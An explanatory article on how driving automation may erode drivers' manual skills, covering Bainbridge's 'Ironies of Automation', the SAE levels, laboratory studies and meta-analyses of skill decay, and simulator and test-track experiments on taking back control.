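# Automation and the loss of operators' skills, and systems that learn from their users

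## What deskilling means and why an operator's skill still matters

Deskilling is a lasting loss of the ability to do a task unaided, caused by leaving the task to a machine. Engineers and psychologists have worried about it in factories and cockpits for decades, and driver assistance has extended the concern to ordinary roads. For example, a driver's car may have steered itself for a year, on the commute and on most longer trips. One evening, on a wet bend, its cameras lose the lane markings and the steering assistance switches off. The driver has a second or two to start judging the grip, slowing down and holding the line. This was routine a year earlier, but it is unclear how much of the ability is left. If the driver does badly, the cause could be the year without practice or something simpler, such as having looked out of the side window for the last half-minute.

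In research on automation, an operator is someone who supervises an automated system and may have to take over from it. Airline pilots are operators in this sense, and so are clinicians who work with software that reads scans.

### Bainbridge's argument

The usual starting point is Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators mostly watch the system and occasionally take over, usually because something has gone wrong.

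Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced controllers can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while novices overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator cannot confidently predict what an action will do and has to wait to see its effect. An odd reading is then hard to interpret, because it could mean a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Similarly, a driver whose car runs wide on a wet bend may not know whether the tyres have lost their grip or the wheel was turned too little.

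Diagnosing the fault also takes knowledge, and Bainbridge thought that this fades too. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The irony is that automation takes over the easy work, which gave operators the practice they need for the rare hard cases it leaves to them. Those cases require more skill than ordinary manual work did.

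Bainbridge measured none of this. The paper cites studies of experienced and inexperienced controllers, but its conclusion that supervisors lose their skill is a plausible inference from them. Bainbridge also noted where the argument is weaker. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. A plant that can shut itself down cheaply does not need an operator to step in. And where a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do. The problem remains for failures that are rare, that shutting down cannot resolve, and that leave a person just enough time to act.

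Bainbridge's remedy was practice, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or time in a simulator. She called it the "final irony" that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in training. Private motorists have no work shifts in which to schedule this practice and no simulators to train in.

### Which vehicles still need a driver

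Whether a car falls in that middle ground depends on who has to respond when its automation fails. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of automation by who drives and who is the fallback when the system cannot continue.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | Fallback |
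|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No sustained part of the driving | The driver drives throughout |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | All the driving, in set conditions | The driver, after a request to take over |
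| 4 | High Driving Automation | All the driving, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | All the driving, everywhere | The system |

The level of automation applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. It describes the role the design gives the driver, so even a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still responsible for watching it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, writes in *Levels of Automation* that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

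In late 2026 nearly every privately owned car that can do some of its own driving is Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best known. The driver must stay attentive and is fully responsible, as Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026) reported in December. Tesla counted 1.74 million paying customers for it in the third quarter, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). In China 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July, a ministry official said in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). Drivers sometimes have to take over. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a journalist on a Californian highway had to grab the wheel when the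 car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching one.

Level 3 automation is barely available on public roads. Mercedes-Benz offered it in the United States from 2023, but only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The newest S-Class launched without it. BMW is withdrawing its version from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) lists high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and customers getting little use out of such systems as causes. General Motors and Ford both aim to introduce Level 3 in 2028. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for speeds up to 50 km/h on named expressways in Chongqing and one for up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News'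 *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. Two months later, a manager at one of the two makers said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* that ordinary consumers could not buy them.

A Level 3 car still needs a competent driver, but it warns the driver before handing over control. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, whom Ta Nea's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026) cites from a Reuters analysis, says such a car must keep driving itself for at least six seconds after it reaches its limits, and probably much longer. Six seconds is enough time to look up, but it may not be enough for a driver who is out of practice to look up, work out what is wrong and steer well.

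Some robotaxis already run without a driver. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, served 14 American cities after an expansion reported in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Baidu's Apollo Go runs without drivers in Dubai. Tesla's Robotaxi does so in parts of several American cities, though in California its vehicles must still have a safety driver. Tesla has said that customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its Robotaxi zones (UA.News, 2026, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*).

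Bainbridge's argument does not apply to someone riding in a car they will never have to steer. It applies again when the same person, after months of not driving, drives home from the edge of the car's service area.

Privately owned cars are moving in a less comfortable direction, with the machine doing more of the everyday driving while the human remains the fallback. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* explains that Mercedes gave up its Level 3 system, which drove by itself in narrow conditions, for one that changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights, in town as well as on the highway, but keeps the driver on call throughout. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no release date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Because the current system also works in town, it leaves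 its owner less driving to practise on than a highway-only system would.

Airlines have used this arrangement for decades, but pilots work under better conditions than drivers. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate from their lectures, in which Abbink points out that airlines select their pilots, train them at length and put them in the cockpit in pairs, with checklists and air traffic control to help. He adds that pilots generally have far more time to react than drivers do. Even so, Abbink considered the problems of automation a concern in aviation and a worse one on the road.

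### What deskilling is not

Suppose the driver does take the wet bend badly. Several explanations would fit, and only one of them is deskilling.

The driver may have been out of the loop, meaning that they had temporarily stopped following the task and needed time to regain control. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once lacks that feel, however skilled they are. They need time and information, and practice at steering would do little for a driver who does not know that the road is wet.

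An aftereffect is a short-lived change in manual performance just after a period of automation. *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills*, from the Center for Automotive Research, reports that drivers who resume control after automated driving do worse than drivers who have been driving by hand. The same summary adds that prolonged use of automation "may" cause a loss of skills. The two claims need separate evidence, because poor driving in the minutes after a handover could be an aftereffect or the lag of someone still out of the loop, and neither shows how that person would drive next week.

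In behavioural adaptation, people keep their skill but use it differently. The OECD defined it in 1990 as behaviour that follows a change to the road or vehicle and that the people who made the change did not intend. De Winter and colleagues give the examples of ships that went faster once they had radar and simulator drivers who chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it. Our driver may have lost no skill but made the bend harder by entering it too fast, because the car had always coped before.

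A novice who starts with automation may never build the skill at all. Bainbridge anticipated this in 1983, when former manual operators monitored the automated plants, which relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. A driver who has lost the skill and one who never had it can look identical on the road, but the first may need only a refresher, while the second needs teaching from the beginning.

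Deskilling also has neighbours among the known problems of automation. De Winter and colleagues list six pitfalls:

- loss of awareness of the situation, or of the mode the system is in
- deskilling
- unbalanced mental workload, with long idle stretches and sudden rushes
- behavioural adaptation
- misuse, or relying on a system more than it deserves
- disuse, or leaving it off when it would help

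They tie all six pitfalls to traded control, where person and machine take turns doing the task, rather than shared control, where both act on it at once. The pitfalls can reinforce one another. Low skill is a suspected cause of misuse, because unskilled operators may delegate more readily, which would further reduce their practice. Disuse should have the opposite effect on skill, because a driver who finds lane-keeping annoying and switches it off keeps steering.

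### What would prove it

De Winter and colleagues treat deskilling as a hypothesis and specify the study that would confirm it. The study must follow two groups over a long period, one that agrees to give up the automation and one that keeps using it. The groups must be comparable at the start. At the end, both must take an unassisted test, meaning one with the automation switched off, because a test with it on would mostly measure the machine's performance.

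The finer points of the design depend on which rival explanations need to be ruled out. A test at the start shows which operators had the skill to begin with. A break between the last automated drive and the final test lets aftereffects fade. Starting the final test with operators already at the controls and watching the road rules out being out of the loop as an explanation, and having everyone take the bend at the same speed rules out a bolder driving style.

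In 2022, three researchers wrote that "experimental evidence for deskilling is scarce" in work on people and automation, and suggested that this is because few people will give up a convenience for a year for a study. The evidence they did find was correlational. In a flight-simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), for instance, short-haul pilots had better manual skills than long-haul pilots, who land less often. But the two groups flew aircraft of different weight classes, and such a comparison cannot easily separate forgetting a skill from never having practised it enough. Laboratory experiments do show that performance falls as the interval without practice grows, but their participants had stopped doing the task altogether, whereas a supervising driver still watches the road. The scarcity of evidence does not count against deskilling, because few researchers had run a study that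 could detect it.

### Two kinds of learning

Operators learn a task by doing it and seeing the result, and they keep the skill in much the same way. Some automated systems also learn from use, updating their behaviour from data they gather while running. This is called in-operation learning, and it is called personalisation when it fits the system to one user.

Tesla's software already includes a rudimentary example of learning from users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the car slows down for speed cameras, but the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car stores the location and stops slowing there. It also uses the owner's parking history to choose where to park.

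Pressing the accelerator at the speed camera is an intervention, an action by which the operator overrides or corrects a running system. It gives the system data and briefly puts the driver in control. Once the car has stored the location, the driver has no further reason to intervene there. The driver loses no skill worth having in this case, but a system that learned to anticipate its driver's steering corrections in bends would take away more useful practice.

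## Laboratory experiments on how unused skills fade

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how manual skills fade. They train people on a task, leave them without practice for weeks or years, and then test them again. These experiments show how much of a skill survives a long gap and how much practice it takes to restore it. They cannot show deskilling itself, because no machine does the task during the gap.

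### The model aeroplane

In a 1958 experiment, Ammons and colleagues had male undergraduates keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. This is a tracking task, in which a person continually corrects an error, as a driver does when holding a lane in a crosswind. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. Each half consisted of five groups of 30, with one group returning after 24 hours and the others after one month, six months, one year and two years.

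In *The Doing*, a review of retention research for the American research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) reports that the longer people had been away, the less skill they had kept. De Winter and colleagues pooled the one-year and two-year groups to see what happened during the retest. People did worse at first than they had at the end of training, but caught up after about 15 minutes. That is a quarter of the original practice time for those who had trained for an hour, and about 3 per cent for those who had trained for eight.

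Eight hours of practice did not protect people from the early drop. Gawron reports no difference after two years between the group that practiced for one hour and the group that practiced for eight. This presumably refers to the start of the retest, since both groups soon returned to their earlier levels.

The drop may not be due to forgetting. Douglas Ammons (1988), in *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill*, retested 13 people on the pursuit rotor, a task of keeping a stylus on a moving target, an average of 15.5 years after they first practised it. He argued that the learning itself does not decay, and that changes in reminiscence, the improvement people often show after a rest from practice, explain both the poor first scores and the quick recovery. If that is right, the skill is intact but takes a few minutes to reach, so a driver who needs it immediately is no better off than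 one who has forgotten it.

Relearning a skill is usually much quicker than learning it. In the early 1900s a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Gardlin and Sitterley reviewed the research in 1972 and concluded that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of practice trials.

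### Steering lasts longer than procedures

Tracking skills fade relatively slowly. Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people on a complex tracking task and tested their retention after intervals of 1 to 24 months. They described retention as "extremely great", although scores fell after the 14th month.

People seem to forget step-by-step procedures, such as a pre-flight check or a fixed sequence of emergency actions, sooner than they lose manual control skills. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1960) gave people 5 or 10 trials of instrument flying and retested them after four months. Participants had lost more of the procedures than of their control of the aircraft, and had forgotten more of the emergency procedures than of those used while manoeuvring. Sitterley and Berge (1972) found a similar pattern in simulated space flight. Control of the vehicle held up fairly well for three months, but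 performance on procedures had fallen a lot after one month and was sharply worse at four. One warm-up run improved performance, and five restored it.

Adams's (1987) *Historical Review and Appraisal of Research*, which covers how people learn and keep motor skills, is the standard source for the finding that people retain continuous skills, such as tracking, better than step-by-step procedures, such as checklists. One possible reason is that an hour of training may provide far more practice at tracking, since each minute involves many small corrections, while one run through a checklist gives a single attempt at each step. A continuous task may also be remembered as a more coherent whole. The difference could also come partly from the scoring, since a forgotten step is an obvious error but a slightly clumsier correction is hard to notice. Prophet's 1976 review of flying skills found no fundamental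 difference between the two kinds of task after accounting for how well organised they were.

Driving involves both continuous control, such as holding a lane, and steps that have to be done in the right order. When a tyre bursts at speed, the driver also has to follow a sequence, which is to hold the wheel straight, ease off the accelerator, and only then brake gently and pull over. A driver who has not steered for a year may still hold the lane but get this sequence wrong, and most drivers have never practised it.

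### How much people lose

Meta-analyses combine many such studies by converting each result to a common scale. The usual measure is the effect size *d*. It is the average score at the retest minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If *d* is −1, the average person at the retest scores at about the 16th percentile of the scores from the end of training.

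Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results on this scale, after leaving out 11 outliers.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
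| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

In these results, people seem to lose as much skill in a week as in a year, which is hard to believe of any one skill. The rows come from different studies of tasks as different as driving and memorising nonsense syllables, and half the results concern gaps of a week or less. A narrower meta-analysis of workplace training, Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), found a smaller average loss (−0.38) and also no clear linear relation with time.

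Arthur and colleagues also found that performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones (−0.75 against −1.15), and far less on tasks scored on speed than on those scored on accuracy (−0.32 against −1.00). But it declined more on continuous tasks than on fixed sequences (−1.04 against −0.71), the opposite of what the earlier experiments suggest. The team suspected a confound, because 85 of the 120 results on continuous tasks came from cognitive work such as problem solving, where skill fades faster than in physical work.

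Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, avoided much of this problem by including only tasks that require physical movement. Tatel calls all such skills "procedural", so the term covers steering as well as checklists. The analysis draws on 457 sources and treats time as a continuous variable. On average, the loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for speed and for measures that mix the two. After a year without regular practice, the predicted loss was 1.18 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.90 for speed. Performance on continuous tasks declined less than performance on fixed sequences on the mixed measures, but not on accuracy. The traditional contrast has some support, though it is less firm than the older reviews suggested.

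*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this work, also expresses the loss as a share of what people gained in training. It estimates that half the gain disappears after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

This finding is compatible with the 15-minute recovery, though it sounds much worse. An effect size measures how far performance has fallen at the time of the test, not how quickly it recovers. A person can have lost most of the training gain at the first attempt and still recover it within the hour.

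Tatel suspects that the estimates of skill loss are, if anything, too small, because many studies average several attempts at the retest. Someone who misses the first golf putt badly and sinks the next nine appears to have forgotten almost nothing. However, only 14 of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis exceeded a year, so the prediction for two years depends heavily on the assumption that skill declines in a straight line.

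### What slows the loss

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that it had a moderate benefit for retention (*d* = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but the amount of overlearning was reported for only 30 of their results.

It is less clear that overlearning makes a skill fade more slowly. Prophet concluded that the amount people forget depends mostly on how long they go without practice and hardly at all on how skilled they were when practice stopped. For example, if two people finish training with scores of 90 and 70 and both lose 20 points over a year, the better-trained person still scores higher. On this view, a driver with 20 years of manual experience has a large reserve of skill, which may hide the decline for some time.

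Spacing means spreading training over several sessions with rests between them. It might matter because, according to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), conditions that make a learner perform worse during training can produce a more durable skill. For tracking tasks, however, the evidence Gawron reviews is weak. Fleishman and Parker found no difference between massed and spaced practice after a week, and a 1954 study of the pursuit rotor found none either.

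The evidence is better for a little practice during the gap itself. Macek and colleagues reported in 1965 that weekly rehearsal over six weeks worked better than a warm-up after two weeks. In Tatel's analysis, people who had occasional chances to perform the task lost about 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month, which is most of the average monthly loss. The analysis compares different studies rather than randomly assigned people, so it may overstate the benefit, but the result fits Bainbridge's advice to give operators a short spell of manual control in every shift.

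Similarity between practice and test made the largest difference of any factor that Arthur and colleagues compared. The average loss was 0.94 standard deviations when people took the retest in the same place and under the same procedure as the original, and 2.07 when either had changed. The size of the gap is very uncertain because only four results fall in the changed group. Its direction is plausible, since familiar surroundings supply cues that help people recall what they learned.

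### Fifteen minutes or six seconds

How useful a 15-minute recovery is depends on when the skill is needed. An airline pilot who plans to land by hand can disconnect the autopilot early in the descent and regain the feel of the aircraft before landing. Most of the early drop in skill should be gone by then.

A driver at 100 km/h covers 25 km in the 15 minutes that recovery takes. A Level 3 car might give six seconds' warning, which is less than 1 per cent of that time and about 170 metres of road, and a Level 2 car may give none. In these cases only the first moments of the retest matter, and a researcher may discard them as warm-up. Drivers who know what is coming can copy the pilot, for instance by switching off the automation 25 km before they leave the motorway for a mountain pass, but they cannot do this for a sensor failure. Even drivers in full practice need time to take over, and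 a loss of skill would add to that time.

The kind of practice that remains matters as well as the amount. Two hypothetical drivers, Anna and Ben, each spend 100 hours a year on motorways and about 167 hours on other roads. Anna automates all of her motorway driving and nothing else. Ben uses automation for three-eighths of his time on every kind of road. Both automate 100 hours a year and drive by hand for about 167, but only Ben still practises driving on motorways.

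Ben still does more than 60 hours of manual motorway driving, and Anna does none. Anna gets plenty of practice at junctions, parking and slow traffic, but none at merging at speed or judging a gap in fast traffic. Her town driving is also poor practice for motorway steering, because the same small turn of the wheel pushes a car sideways several times harder at 100 km/h than at 30. If her automation fails, it will fail on the motorway, where she no longer practises driving by hand. A survey of only hours at the wheel would give her and Ben the same result.

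### Students, simple tasks and nothing to supervise

Many participants in these experiments were young, and the studies in Gawron's review relied heavily on male undergraduates and military trainees. They had typically learned the task a few hours or weeks before the gap began. An experienced motorist has had thousands of hours of practice, so forgetting may do less damage. The tasks were also artificial, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. Both differences suggest that the laboratory figures exaggerate what drivers would lose. However, tracking a target on a simple apparatus leaves out most of what makes driving hard, such as spotting a hazard and deciding how to respond.

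Unlike these participants, supervising drivers keep watching the task, which might preserve some of their skill. Mental practice helps people retain what they have learned, and Driskell and colleagues found in 1994 that it helps more with cognitive tasks than physical ones. A driver who keeps thinking through what they would do next might therefore stay good at reading traffic while their steering gets worse, but one who only watches the road may gain nothing. Supervision could also do harm that a break from practice does not, by teaching people to wait for the machine to act. These experiments do not show which of these effects occur.

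## Simulator and test-track experiments with drivers who take back control

The volunteers in those retention experiments had stopped doing their task completely. Driving researchers usually study something closer to supervision, over much shorter periods. They let a car drive someone for a few minutes, return control to that person, and compare their driving with how people drive when they have been in control throughout.

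A typical session begins with manual driving as a baseline. The automation then takes over for anything from a minute to an hour. In some experiments the car ends this phase with a take-over request, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard. In others a hazard appears, and the driver has to notice it and act without a prompt. In *Engaging with highly automated driving* (Louw, Merat and Jamson, 2014), drivers met a stationary vehicle after one minute of automation, which they had spent either watching the road or reading from an iPad. They recognised the danger later than in manual control, and then avoided it faster and more erratically.

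Researchers mostly rely on these measures:

- take-over time, the seconds between the request and the moment the driver switches off the automation by steering, braking or pressing a button
- time to collision, the seconds left before impact at the current speed when the driver starts to react
- time headway, the gap to the car in front, in seconds
- standard deviation of lateral position, or how much the car wanders within its lane
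- collisions, and the peak acceleration during the manoeuvre

Lane keeping depends mostly on how well a driver controls the car, but the driver largely chooses the gap to the car in front. A driver who follows more closely after a period of automated driving may be just as skilled as before but less cautious.

### How long a take-over takes

*Automation aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports that Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. The studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the pooled figure doesn't describe any particular situation. Drivers' times depended on how long they had before a collision, whether they had practised the procedure, whether they were holding something, and whether the car gave a take-over request.

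A driver who presses the take-over button within two seconds may still drive badly afterwards, because they may not know what is in the next lane. The review *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the other cars. People needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. According to other work in the review, people need around 8 seconds to become aware of a developing hazard and around 12 to feel safe enough to take over.

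A Level 3 car that gives six seconds' warning therefore leaves drivers enough time to take the wheel, but perhaps too little to understand the traffic around them. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Pipkorn (2022) found that drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers do for up to 15 seconds after the request to take back control.

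*The Out of the Loop Concept* (Merat, 2019) presents definitions of being in, on and out of the loop that were agreed by an international working group. They depend on whether the driver is in physical control and how closely they are monitoring the situation. Someone who supervises without steering is "on the loop", the middle state, and a Level 2 driver is supposed to stay there.

### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

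A Level 2 car may not prompt the driver to take back control. Wang and He (2026) describe silent failures, in which the system misses a hazard or plans a path into it and keeps driving without a warning. The driver then has to spot the problem and decide that the car will not handle it.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) separated these two steps in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. They put 48 regular drivers in a moving-base simulator in Leeds and recorded their eye movements. Each person made four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph, two by hand and two with hands-off Level 2 automation, in daylight and after dark. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the driver's path. Half of these events became real hazards, and in the other half the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car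 waited. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect hazards and that they would have to step in.

Drivers first looked at the hazard at about the same time whether or not they were steering. In one of the six events, drivers using automation looked sooner, but Lee and colleagues suspect that this was a fluke. Drivers' responses after that first look did differ. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering response, measured from when the hazard became real, for instance when the pedestrian stepped into the road.

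| Hazard | Driving by hand | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

At 30 mph, the delays of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds amount to between 9 and 14 metres of travel. Drivers using automation were also less likely to respond at all to a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb. People often slowed down as a precaution when they were steering, but tended to wait until they were certain when they were supervising the automation.

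Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers expected the car to respond despite the instructions, or waited until the last moment to see whether it would. Moving the hands back to the wheel may also have taken time. Lost skill can't explain the late braking, because every participant drove in both modes on the same visit, in varying order, and those who braked late with the automation on braked earlier without it.

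Drivers may not notice that they react later under automation. In a Macquarie University study led by George Nasser and published in *Applied Ergonomics*, people covered about six kilometres in a simulator. According to the university's own account, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher under automation than in manual driving, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. This applied both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Downes gives neither the number of drivers nor the size of the differences, so the study is better evidence for the pattern than for how much it matters.

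Nasser calls this an out-of-the-loop effect, in which drivers pay less attention as their trust in the car grows. Lee's eye-tracking data suggest a slightly different explanation. A car travels further before its driver reacts if the driver is slower to see the hazard or slower to decide to act, and in Leeds only the decision took longer. If so, drivers who don't have to steer may well see more of the street and still brake later, and the drivers in Leeds may have been right to rate their awareness highly. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* also said that they could monitor their surroundings more with Autopilot on.

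The delay may grow over the course of a drive. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Overall, drivers did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving manually, but their performance declined faster during the automated drive.

### Following too closely

Other experiments study ordinary driving after a period of automation. A 2014 German simulator experiment imitated a convoy of electronically linked cars travelling close together. Nineteen people followed a car by hand for 12 km, rode under automation for 33 km with a gap of only 0.3 seconds (about 8 metres at 100 km/h), then drove another 12 km by hand. A control group of 22 drove the whole way manually.

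Drivers kept an average gap of 2.7 seconds to the vehicle ahead before the automated stretch and 2.1 seconds after it, about 17 metres less at their speed. A few closed to 0.5 seconds. The control group's gaps tended to lengthen over 60 km. After about 10 km of manual driving, or some six minutes, the automated group returned to roughly the gap it had kept just before the automation came on.

In the same experiment, the cars wandered more in their lane after automation, with the standard deviation of lateral position rising from 0.18 to 0.22 metres. The control group's steering deteriorated by a similar amount, presumably because a long simulator drive on a dull road is tiring. Without that group, the change could have been wrongly attributed to automation. The control was imperfect, since the researchers added it later, at a different university and with younger participants. The comparison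 still showed that the closer following was probably an aftereffect of automation and that the poorer lane-keeping probably was not.

Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, found the same effect in town traffic. As part of L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, they recruited 32 drivers and could analyse data from 28. The participants first followed a car manually, keeping an average gap of 3.78 seconds. They then had several five-minute spells of automation, which kept a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, and drove manually after each one. Their average gap in those later manual drives was 2.7 seconds.

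Half the participants had to play a visual search game during automation, as a Level 3 driver might, and the other half were free to look around. The game made no difference to how closely they followed afterwards, but the gap the automation had kept did. Drivers shortened their following gap by 1.25 seconds after the short gap and by 0.9 seconds after the long one. Most had judged the short gap unsafe, and almost all said they had not copied it.

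The 0.35-second difference between those two figures is the part of this result that can most confidently be attributed to automation, because the researchers varied the order of the short and long gaps. Everyone drove the baseline first and no group drove manually throughout, so some of the remaining 0.9 seconds could come from drivers getting used to the simulator. That is less likely because the German control group's gaps did not shrink over time, but that group drove on a different road at a much higher speed.

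Neither experiment found a loss of control. Drivers in the L3Pilot study held their new, shorter gap as steadily as the old one, and on average it was still longer than the gap many people keep in real traffic. Their sense of what is close seems to have shifted, either because their eyes had adapted or because they had sat through several minutes of close following without incident.

### On a real track

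Simulators cannot reproduce all the forces that a driver feels through the seat and the wheel, so Pipkorn and colleagues ran their experiment in a Volvo on a rural test track outside Gothenburg. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden human plays the part of the machine. A driver in the back seat did the "automated" driving with a second steering wheel.

The 17 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs had nothing to do with automated driving. They followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h and played a game on a tablet while their own car drove itself. Then a tone sounded, the seat belt tightened, and they had six seconds to switch the automation off by holding down two buttons. About five to seven seconds after this request, the car in front changed lane and revealed a simulated road-work zone, where cones forced the driver to steer carefully along a set path. Each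 driver first went through the zone manually as a baseline, then after 4.5 minutes of automation and after 14 minutes, in varying order.

Nobody crashed. Drivers began to steer earlier after automation than in the baseline, with 3.2 to 3.4 seconds to go rather than 3.0. They also reached a higher speed, about 68 km/h compared with 65, and a higher peak sideways acceleration, 1.5 to 1.6 metres per second squared compared with 1.3. Evasive steering starts at about 4, so these were gentle manoeuvres. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that drivers had slowed down while finding the pedals and then sped up to catch the car in front.

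Drivers took about half a second longer to take over after the longer spell. Most of the difference came from four people who clicked the buttons, as they would with cruise control, instead of holding them for the required 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the averages were 3.1 and 2.9 seconds. Redesigning the buttons would probably help more than improving drivers' skills.

Besides having a small sample, the experiment always ran the manual baseline first, and every driver had already practised the cones once. Familiarity with the route could have helped drivers on the later runs and hidden some harm from the automation.

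### Why the simulator and the track disagree

In simulator experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed, drivers taking over from automation reacted later than manual drivers, and their accelerations were 1.7 to 3 times as high. On the test track they reacted earlier, and the ratio was at most 1.3.

The timing of the warning probably explains much of the gap. In those simulator studies, the take-over request and the hazard arrived together, so the time drivers spent finding the wheel and pedals counted toward their reaction time to the hazard. On the track, drivers had several seconds to get ready, and most were driving manually again by the time they saw the cones.

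Track experiments support this explanation, because drivers can do very badly there as well. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes an assisted-driving experiment in which participants supervised a car that steered itself reliably until an object appeared in the lane. The car gave no warning and did nothing to avoid the object. One third of the drivers responded late or not at all, and crashed. Drivers crashed just as often when they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn's later thesis reports that nobody crashed when drivers received a take-over request before the same event. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that simulators create the problem, since both groups were in a real car. However, the groups differed in more than the warning. Those who received it had handed over the driving completely and knew that the car would alert them to take over, while those who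 crashed had been supervising a system that seemed to need no help.

The benefit of keeping a hand on the wheel is less clear. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hussain and colleagues in which hands-on drivers reacted faster to silent failures than hands-off drivers. Holding the wheel may save a moment once a driver has decided to steer, but it may not help a driver who expects the car to steer.

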